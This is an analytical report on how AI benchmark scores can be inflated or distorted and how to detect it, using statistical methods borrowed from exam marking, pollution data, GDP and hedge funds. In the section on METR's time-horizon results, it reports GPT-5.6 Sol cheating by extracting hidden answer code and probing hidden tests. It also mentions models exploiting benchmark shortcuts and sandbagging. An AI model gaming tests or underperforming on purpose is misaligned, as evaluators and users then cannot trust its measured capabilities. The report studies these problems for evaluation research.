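1. Set aside the scores that teachers might have changed, and the scores those papers would have received instead.
2. Fit a smooth curve, here a sixth-degree polynomial, to the number of exams at every other score.
3. Extend the curve across the gap to estimate the honest counts.
4. Compare these with the real counts. The shortfall below the pass mark should match the excess at or just above it, and the average of the two is the estimated number of inflated exams.

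In maths and science, teachers had to re-mark papers that scored from 60 to 64. They could add single points of partial credit, so an inflated paper would usually score exactly 65. In English, one more point on an essay typically raised the final score by four, so inflated papers would score between 65 and 68.

Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated scores on 5.7% of all core exams and on 43.9% of those close enough to a pass mark for a small change to matter. The latter rate varied by school, from about 24% near the bottom of the range to about 56% near the top, and no sizeable group of schools had a rate close to zero.

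Two features of the scores suggest that the pattern did not come from honest re-marking, which could produce a similar one by correcting mistakes only in papers that narrowly failed. In maths and science, honest corrections would have carried some papers well past the pass mark, but almost all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one more essay point takes a paper from 60 to 64, so honest corrections should have partly refilled the gap at 64, but if anything, more papers were missing there than at the scores just below it. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important pass marks, but the state marked those centrally, and their scores showed no kink.

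In February 2011, the Wall Street Journal exposed the practice. That May, the state banned schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed. In 2012, some schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the exams at central locations, and by June 2013 all the city's high schools had adopted central marking. The table shows the estimated share of near-miss exams that teachers inflated to reach 65.

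| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the re-marking ban | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The 2012 comparison is close to an experiment, although nobody assigned schools to the pilot at random. Central marking removed the remaining inflation at pilot schools, while inflation at other schools barely changed. The data cannot show whether central marking would have been enough on its own, because the re-marking ban already applied to every school.

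Official incentives explain little of the inflation. Schools inflated 60.0% of near-miss exams in 2001 and 2002, before the city and federal government began to judge schools by these results, and 42.4% from 2008 to 2010. Schools that had missed their federal targets inflated scores at almost the same rate as schools that had met them. In an experiment that tied staff bonuses partly to Regents results, schools eligible for the bonus inflated slightly fewer near-miss exams than the control schools. Dee and colleagues suggest that teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

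This method relies on a kink in the score distribution, so it cannot detect general leniency. If teachers had added two points to every paper, the whole distribution would have moved up and kept its smooth shape.

### Pollution readings at the "blue sky" limit

Chinese cities faced both a daily and an annual threshold for air pollution. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the city's air pollution index was 100 or less. According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, from 2003 a city needed at least 80% blue-sky days in a year (292 of 365) to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 it needed 85% (311 of 365). The index also affected local governments' performance evaluations, and the cities reported their own data.

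In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) tested each city's daily readings of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) from 2001 to 2010 for a break in the distribution at the blue-sky limit. About half the cities had one. With the usual 5% error rate, chance alone would flag about one city in twenty.

Ghanem and Zhang then used a matching method, which compares similar observations, to identify the conditions under which irregularities occurred. They found that suspicious readings tended to appear on days when they were hardest to detect, a pattern that faulty instruments would be unlikely to produce.

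Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimated annual manipulation for 111 cities in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data*. For Beijing, they estimated that 4% to 16.8% of reported blue-sky days were manipulated, depending on the year. If the city reported 250 such days in a year, that would be 10 to 42 days.

A break at the limit can come from real improvements as well as altered readings. City officials who expect a value of 103 could order factories to cut production for the afternoon, which would really make the air cleaner. Similarly, when a developer trains an AI model to meet a specification, the model really does become more capable.

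### Official growth and household shopping

Smoothing need not involve a threshold, so a density test is of little use for detecting it. One alternative is to compare the official series with a proxy that tends to change with it and that nobody has a reason to manage. According to an American Economic Association article, a senior Chinese official told an ambassador in 2007 that the country's GDP figures were "man-made" and that he looked at indicators such as rail freight instead.

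For years, China's official statistics showed very stable growth and inflation. Stable growth and inflation make a government look competent, so it has a stake in reporting them. Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu (2016), in *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?*, checked the official figures against household spending. As households become richer, they spend a smaller share of their budget on necessities such as grain and a larger share on luxuries such as eating out, a relation called an Engel curve.

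The method first compares rich and poor households at a single date. Because they face broadly the same prices, the comparison shows how quickly the food share falls as real spending rises. The method then calculates how much real growth would explain the change in the average food share over time.

Suppose the food share of household spending falls by 0.1 percentage points for every 1% increase in real spending. In one year, household spending in yuan rises by 10%, which the official statistics divide into 2% inflation and 8% real growth. The food share should then fall by 0.8 points. If it falls by only 0.5, real growth and inflation were probably both closer to 5%. An error in either official figure causes an opposite error in the other.

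According to Nakamura and colleagues, official figures overstated price inflation and understated growth in the 1990s, when price inflation was low. Official price inflation rose in the 2000s, but true price inflation was higher still, so the figures overstated consumption growth. These opposite errors fit smoothing better than they fit a government trying only to look richer, which would have overstated growth in both periods.

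The estimates depend on the Engel curve staying the same. The food share can change without any change in real income if tastes change or if food prices rise faster than other prices. Nakamura and colleagues found similar patterns when they used other categories, including clothing as a share of all spending and grain as a share of food spending. A change in tastes could explain the results only if it affected all these categories in a similar way.

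Agreement between the categories makes it more credible that the series is too smooth, but it doesn't show that anyone smoothed it deliberately. Statisticians who were slow to update their price samples could have produced the same result.

### Hedge-fund returns

Hedge funds are private investment funds, mostly for institutions and wealthy people. Investors often compare them by their Sharpe ratio, which is a fund's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A fund can therefore look better by reporting steadier returns, even if the average stays the same.

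Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, studied 908 funds. Their model treats each reported return as a weighted average of the true returns for the current and recent months. With three months, this is

reported(t) = aR(t) + bR(t−1) + cR(t−2), where a + b + c = 1

and R is the true return. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and true returns are independent from month to month. Reported returns then have the correct average, but their standard deviation is only √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.68 of the true figure. This raises the Sharpe ratio by 47%. Each reported return also has a correlation of 0.46 with the one before. Researchers can work backwards from such correlations to estimate the weights and correct the Sharpe ratio.

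Getmansky and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause was illiquid assets, which rarely trade and so often lack a current market price. If a bond hasn't traded for weeks, the fund may value it at an old price or an estimate, so a fall in its true value enters the accounts gradually. The estimated weights varied considerably between funds with different investment styles, as one would expect if illiquid assets were the cause.

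But a manager with several estimates of a bond's price could choose among them to smooth the returns deliberately, which would produce the same weights. Holding back gains, as in the theory of income smoothing, would also leave positive correlations. One therefore cannot tell an honest fund with illiquid assets from a dishonest one from returns alone.

### Applying these methods to AI scores

A density test needs many scores around the same threshold. If the invented company sample had contained 100 companies instead of 10,000, in the same proportions, the z of −7.1 would have been only −0.7. Reaching the usual level of significance would take about 750 companies. AI scores might cluster more closely around a threshold, which would reduce that number, but a few dozen releases would be enough only if the distortion were very large.

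Combining scores from different tests would provide more data, but the disagreement over company profits shows that this can mislead. Developers may be able to raise a score on a long agent test by 5 points with a better scaffold, but a multiple-choice score by only 1 point. If the analyst used the same interval width for both, it would be too wide for one or too narrow for the other, and real bunching could disappear. Short tests can also produce false spikes. On a test with 198 questions, possible scores are about half a point apart, so some narrow intervals would contain two possible scores and others only one. Dee and colleagues had to correct for similar spikes because two raw marks sometimes converted to the same Regents score.

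The pass marks and the blue-sky limit were also numbers, while many AI safety thresholds are descriptions that staff have to interpret, which leaves no critical score for results to bunch around. Discretion in marking seems to deserve particular attention, because inflation in the exam data was more common in English and social studies, where essays and open questions carried more weight, than in maths and science.

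Using an answer key did not entirely prevent score inflation. One chemistry exam in 2001 had only multiple-choice questions, and its scores still jumped at both pass marks, though by less than on similar exams. Distortion can also occur where the official rewards are small. Teachers inflated scores even when they gained little themselves, and an evaluator might similarly give a colleague's model the benefit of the doubt.

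Rule changes may be more useful when data are scarce, because their effects can be large. If a safety duty began to depend on a test that developers already reported, researchers could compare scores before and after the change, using developers outside the rule as a control group. The comparison would be less reliable than in New York, where similar students took similar exams each year. Every new AI model differs from the last, so a sudden change in scores might reflect a real change in capability.

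Correlations between successive steps are harder to use. Ten releases produce only nine steps, so the standard error of the correlation is roughly 1/√9, or 0.33, and a true correlation of 0.5 would often be indistinguishable from zero. Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how regular AI progress should be. Finance researchers, by contrast, can assume that the true returns on frequently traded assets are hard to predict from past returns.

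Comparison with a proxy seems more promising because it could raise doubts about even a single model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, could take the place of the household survey. Researchers would use them to estimate how scores on a prominent benchmark usually relate to scores on an obscure test that no developer advertises. If a new model scored far higher on the prominent benchmark than its obscure-test score predicted, researchers would have reason to suspect inflation. But a developer could produce the same gap honestly by concentrating on the skills in the prominent benchmark, so researchers would need several obscure tests of those skills to tell the two explanations apart.

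## Experiments that change the test set-up or select among runs

Anyone with access to an AI model can test it again with a different prompt, scaffold or scoring rule, whereas nobody can rerun a company's financial year under different accounting rules. Since the model is the same each time, any change in its score comes from the testing or from chance. These experiments measure how much choice a developer has over the score it publishes.

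### Prompts, scaffolds and servers

GPQA Diamond is a simple benchmark to run. Each item is a fixed question with four possible answers, so testers mainly choose the wording of the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Even so, the research organisation Epoch AI compared four widely used testing programs and found that no two had the same set-up. Their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1, and only two included an instruction to think step by step.

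Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, with different prompts and temperatures. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant on a test of 198 questions, and scores varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same. Chance alone usually produces a gap between the best and worst of several results. For example, five results with a standard deviation of 2.5 points span about 5.8 points on average.

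The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think one prompt was better than another. A developer could still publish the score of 80 and leave out the 74, which would be best-of-k reporting with prompts in place of runs. However, Epoch AI says that developers' own figures on this test match independent ones.

Scaffolds have a much larger effect. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real software bugs. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The standard error of a score near 65% on 500 problems is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

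The right scaffold depends on the purpose of the test. Testers who want to compare models can give them all the same basic scaffold, while those who want to know the most a model can do need to test it in a leading product built around it. Adapting the scaffold to each model can bring out real ability, but it also lets the developer keep adjusting until the score goes up.

Technical failures also leave a choice about how to count problems that were not run. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of difficulties with the test infrastructure. A model that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70%, but it would score 66.8% if the 23 missing problems counted as failures.

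Many people use open-weight models through outside companies that host them. Epoch AI tested one model, GLM-4.6, on GPQA Diamond through 15 of these providers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%. Some providers rejected requests when traffic was heavy, and others cut answers short. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids in its published results. Faults like these mostly lower scores, so when an outsider gets a lower score than the developer, the cause may be a faulty provider rather than inflation by the developer.

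Developers' launch announcements often combine results from different set-ups in one table. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared four announcements from early September 2026. Anthropic's table listed its own Claude Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and Google copied that figure. Meta's table listed the same model at 68.3%. On another test, AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%.

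Marie attributes such gaps to differences in the test version, scaffold, tools, budget or scoring, but the announcements don't give enough detail to tell which. Meta's figures for its rivals were lower on one test and much higher on the other, so the gaps aren't evidence that it consistently marked them down. Marie worries most about unequal effort. A developer may test its new model with the latest scaffold and the highest reasoning setting, then compare it with older or less carefully tuned results for other developers' models.

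### Two results that depend on a rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with this scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its interim submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

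| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

An invented example helps explain the large differences. Suppose ten of the tasks would each take a person about 16 hours. The model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The estimated time horizon would be below 16 hours, about 16 hours and above 16 hours, respectively. When a test has few long tasks, the scoring of a handful of attempts can change the estimate greatly.

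METR published all three figures because it considered none of them robust. A horizon of 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably, and excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

OpenAI had a stake in the outcome. METR concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR based its overall judgement partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but using the trend to pick one of the three estimates would have been a mistake. If evaluators always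 published the figure closest to the trend, their series would become smoother even if nobody intended to mislead.

Cheating is a wider problem in tests where models use tools. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that models exploited shortcuts in 67% of the runs examined on one science benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the puzzle test mentioned earlier, shows how much a harness can affect scores. Models play unfamiliar games without instructions, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. The official harness used to discard the model's private reasoning after every move and drop the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games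 rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise long conversations instead of losing the beginning.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, later found an even larger effect than OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's September 2026 results for two harnesses on a non-public set of games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

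| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter, are each harness's best result, and they come from different levels of reasoning effort. Picking the best result makes little difference for the Provider Adapter, whose six scores average 98.3%. The choice of harness affects the score far more. At high effort, Astra scores 45 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, and it scores higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

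ARC Prize published both sets of results because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so it is better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize has said it will continue to report both, clearly labelled.

Publishing several figures with the conditions behind them isn't distortion, even if they are as far apart as 62.7% and 99.9%. A neutral laboratory using the same harness should get about the same number, and readers can choose the figure that suits their question. Distortion occurs when someone quotes only the most convenient figure or compares figures from different set-ups as if they belonged to one series.

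That soon happened to Astra's score. OpenAI reported 99.9% in its launch announcement. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts, many outlets, including TNW, then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparison suggests a jump of 92 points between the models. When both use the Standard harness, the jump is 55 points, which is still very large.

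### Llama 4 and private tests on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which appeared in second place on Chatbot Arena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer and blogger Willison added a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4* when he noticed in Meta's announcement that the score of 1417 belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

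LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, released more than 2,000 of the comparisons that people had voted on. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version of Meta's Maverick gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, often with emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. When LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

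Meta had some defence, since the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and the submitted model's name included the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. Neowin reported that a Meta executive also denied that the company had manipulated its scores. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, treat that last remark as an admission of manipulation.

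LeCun made the remark in an interview that was highly critical of Meta, so it might be unwise to rely on it alone. But Meta itself said in its announcement that the Chatbot Arena score came from an experimental version, so that part of the case does not depend on his account. Launching one variant with another variant's score is selective reporting by this report's definitions. It also makes the released model look better than a neutral test of that model would.

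The episode led people to ask how many other versions Meta had tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, whose main authors work at Cohere, a rival AI company, gives a partial answer. Singh and her co-authors collected random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and looked for models under private names. They found 27 from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

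Singh and colleagues could not see the private models' final scores, so they estimated the benefit of choosing among them in two other ways. The first was the simulation described earlier, in which choosing the best of 20 variants gained about 50 points. The summary of findings in *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a conflicting gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants, which would require the variants' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points instead of 27. Because the spread is assumed, the simulation can show that selection raises scores, but not by how much.

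The second was an experiment on Chatbot Arena itself. Cohere submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Cohere also submitted different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. The lowest-scoring variant got 1059 and the highest 1097, with nine models ranked between them. On the usual rating scale, a lead of 38 points means winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

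LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. They did, and a gap of 17 points is unremarkable when each score has a standard error of about 11. But a developer who chose the better of two such scores would still gain about 6 points on average.

LMArena also said the authors had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new people voted, because luck in the early votes does not carry over to later ones. It denied giving large companies special treatment, saying any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

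Further voting should eliminate the gain from picking the highest scorer among identical copies of a model, because all of it is luck. When the copies are different variants, some of the gain is real and should remain, since the winner may be better at giving answers that people prefer. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which seems fair if they then release that model. But most benchmarks don't collect new votes, so a lucky score in a launch announcement stays uncorrected unless someone repeats the test.

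Keeping the other variants' scores private is also a problem. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply on social media had not addressed this point. He argued that the system gives companies a strong incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best, and that the hidden results would help people judge how well each company builds models.

In its longer response, LMArena promised that if a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has collected another 2,000 votes. The rule deals with luck in the original votes, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the scores of the rejected variants.

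### Choosing the prompt

A developer can also choose among prompts instead of model variants. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied this with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find texts with a similar meaning, often for a search engine. Many newer embedding models take a short instruction that describes the task, and their scores depend on its wording. MTEB, a popular set of leaderboards, publishes the result for one prompt per task and lets developers supply their own prompts.

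Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six open-weight models on 11 tasks, including search, classification and grouping similar documents. They had three language models write 15 prompts each for every task, checked that the prompts made sense and removed near-duplicates, which left about 40 per task. They ran every model with every prompt to get the range of scores an ordinary user might get, then looked at where each published score fell within that range.

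If developers had chosen their prompts at random, about half the published scores should have been above the median across prompts, but for most models the share was higher. Qwen3's published score on a search task, for example, matched a small cluster of unusually good results. However, three models in the BGE family had published scores near the bottom of the range on several tasks, so a better choice of prompt would have made them look stronger.

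A developer can bias a benchmark score without intending to, by trying several prompts while building a model, keeping the one that works best and reporting the score it gives. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this to scientists who try several analyses and publish the one with the clearest result, often without realising that this exaggerates their findings.

Some of the high scores may have an even more innocent explanation. A model may work best with the kind of instruction it saw in training, and users who follow the developer's advice would benefit too. The published score would then be accurate for them but too high for people who write their own prompts. The study can't easily separate this from selective reporting. It also covers only small models, with up to 0.6 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to large chatbots.

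Prompt choice affected rankings as well as scores. When bge-large used its best prompts and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave one model its best prompts and its rivals their worst, any of the six could come first, including the one that normally came last. No developer could arrange this on a public leaderboard, because each chooses only its own prompts. A company has much more control over the comparison when it tests its rivals itself for a table in its launch announcement.

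### Training towards the test

A developer can also prepare a model for a test before running it. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena while keeping total training constant. They scored it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts designed to predict Arena results. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9% but improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

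This kind of training isn't cheating, since the model never sees the test questions and may become better at that type of task. But it makes comparisons harder, because some developers do more of it than others. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tried to correct for this by giving older and newer models the same task-specific training before testing them. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, this removed much of the newer models' apparent advantage at a given amount of computing power. Part of the rise in benchmark scores over time may therefore come from better preparation for the test.

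Contamination, a more serious problem, occurs when a test's own questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data, so that the model can remember answers instead of working them out. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) measured it by comparing a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the originals should do worse on the reworded versions.

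Rewording can make questions harder for everyone, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted the drop in accuracy they found in a clean model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, even clean models did about 21 points worse on the reworded items. To check their method, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. After the correction, training on the test questions raised accuracy on the original wording by 18.7 points relative to the reworded version. Two control models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such effect.

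They then ranked 47 publicly released models, once on the original questions and once on the reworded ones. The rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect much larger shifts, since one of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, when the questions changed. In a simulation, contamination had to give half the models an advantage of about 16 points on half the questions before it noticeably changed the order. Among the public models, 95% of the measured advantages were 3.5 points or less.

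This is good evidence that contamination did not determine how these models ranked, but weaker evidence about how much it raised their scores. If every model had memorised a test to the same degree, the rankings would be the same as if none had. The models also date from the period of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so later models could differ. The main check also missed models trained on reworded copies of a test, although a further comparison with newly written questions detected them.

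Stable rankings are more reassuring to a buyer who wants the best model than to a regulator who uses a fixed threshold. If contamination adds 5 points to every score, the order stays the same, but a model that should have scored 62% would score 67% and pass a 65% threshold.

Sandbagging, mentioned earlier, uses the same freedom to make a model score below its ability.

All these experiments measure what a developer could do and how large the effect would be, but not how often developers do it. Researchers chose many of the prompts, scaffolds and training mixes to find out how far a score could move, so a 15-point difference between scaffolds doesn't imply that published scores are 15 points too high. Llama 4 is a documented case of a developer using this freedom, but one case can't show how common the practice is. Measuring that would require either developers' records of their unpublished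 runs or independent scores for many models.

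## Published scores compared with independent measurements

Epoch AI has repeated several tests on models whose developers had already published scores. Its results on GPQA Diamond almost matched the published scores, but its earlier results on harder mathematics differed from them by a large margin.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with the result of its own runs.

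| Model | Reported score | Independent score | Standard error | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | +0.55 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | +0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | +1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | +0.62 |
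| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | +0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

None of these gaps exceeds 1.00 standard errors, and a gap must exceed 1.96 to be statistically significant at the usual level. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral had published no GPQA score for the model compared here, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

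The test could easily miss moderate inflation in a single model. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap must be about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. If a developer had inflated a score by 4 points and the standard error were 2.7, the test would detect it only about a third of the time.

Pooling the eight models gives a more sensitive test. The figures in the rest of this subsection are our own calculations from Epoch AI's table. The average gap is +0.7 points with a standard error of 1.0, giving a 95% interval of −1.2 to +2.5. Without Mistral, the average is +1.1 and the interval is −0.9 to +3.1. These results are consistent with an average inflation of 2 points but very hard to reconcile with one of 5 points.

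The gaps also look suspiciously small. If they varied as much as the standard errors imply, the squares of the figures in the last column should add up to about 8, and there would be about a 7% chance of a total as low as the 3.0 observed. This might look like smoothing, where developers keep their figures close to what everyone expects.

Epoch AI's standard error overstates how far apart two honestly reported scores should be, because it includes luck in the choice of questions. The published and independent scores came from the same questions, so that luck cancels out of the gap between them, as it does from the gap between successive models in a series.

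The table allows a rough estimate of what remains. For Llama 4 Maverick, the formula for a single run gives a standard error of 3.3 points, but Epoch AI's is 2.8, presumably because Epoch averaged several runs. Averaging reduces only run-to-run variation, whose standard deviation must then be at least √(3.34² − 2.8²), or about 1.8 points. Four other models also have standard errors below the single-run figure, and the same calculation for all five gives 1.3 to 2.3 points. The typical gap in the table (root mean square) is 1.7 points. So the scores agree about as closely as one would expect if each developer had honestly published a single run.

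But the same correction strengthens the evidence for an average gap. The seven self-reported scores are 1.1 points too high on average, which is statistically significant. The standard error, estimated from how much the gaps differ from one another, is 0.4, and the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.1. However, this result is based on only seven models and depends on leaving out Mistral. A cruder test, which only counts how many gaps are positive (six of the seven), is not significant, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time.

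The excess, if real, is small. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, publishing the better of two runs would add about 1.0 point, and publishing the best of ten would add 2.8. The second figure is above the top of the interval, so it seems unlikely that developers routinely publish the best of ten runs on this test. A developer that knows which prompt and settings suit its own model would also score slightly higher than an outsider.

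Repeating the same test cannot detect memorisation, because a model that had memorised GPQA questions would score too high in both columns and the gap would be zero. The table also cannot show whether any developer smooths its scores. That would take a series of paired scores from one developer, and the table has only one model from each.

### Well-known tests and obscure ones

A different comparison, between tests that developers advertise and tests they ignore, should reveal memorised questions and training aimed at a particular test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison. Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the result, funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

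They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

to 1,324 scores. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

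To look for gaming, Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. This group included GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, but not Balrog, which uses games, or GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. The benchmarks no developer had reported tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks created since 2024. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks, and they selected ten of the others.

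Ho and colleagues then estimated every model's capability twice, once from each class of benchmark. Separate fits have no common scale, so they included one benchmark in both as an anchor, repeated the analysis with different anchors, and averaged the results. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. To see whether chance could explain this difference, they split the benchmarks at random many times and measured the difference for each split. The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor. They found no statistically significant evidence of optimization or strategic reporting.

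They describe 0.12 units as a sixth of a year of progress, which matches the faster rate they estimate for the period since April 2024. At their overall rate of 0.55 units a year, it would be more than a fifth of a year. The gap between OpenAI's o3 (2.51) and GPT-5 (2.65) is only slightly larger, at 0.14 units. An effect of that size would hardly affect a long-run trend, but it could change which of two leading models looks better.

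Ho and colleagues give no confidence interval for the effect. An average p-value of 0.22 suggests a standard error between 0.10 and 0.16 units, depending on whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. By this rough estimate, the data can't rule out either zero effect or an effect of 0.3 units, which is about half a year of progress.

The classification is also crude. One mention by one developer puts a benchmark in the optimized-for class for every model, including models from companies that took no interest in it. If a developer prepared for a test, did badly and published nothing, the test counts as ignored. Such mislabelling would shrink the measured difference.

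The method can find gaming only if some models do more of it than others. In the equation, a score depends only on the difference between C and D, so if every developer raised its models' capability on one benchmark by the same amount, that benchmark would mostly appear easier in the fit. The method is also poorly suited to finding lucky runs in launch announcements, because the data include Epoch AI's own test results as well as scores collected from elsewhere.

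### How often anyone checks

These comparisons require scores from two parties for the same model and benchmark, which are rarely available. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations.

When a score has only one source, that source is usually someone other than the model's developer. The share with the developer as the only source is highest on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a long task with tools, at 15.1%. On safety benchmarks it is 0.8%. Scaffolds also matter most on agentic benchmarks, so developers' figures are most likely to go unchecked where their choice of scaffold can affect the score most.

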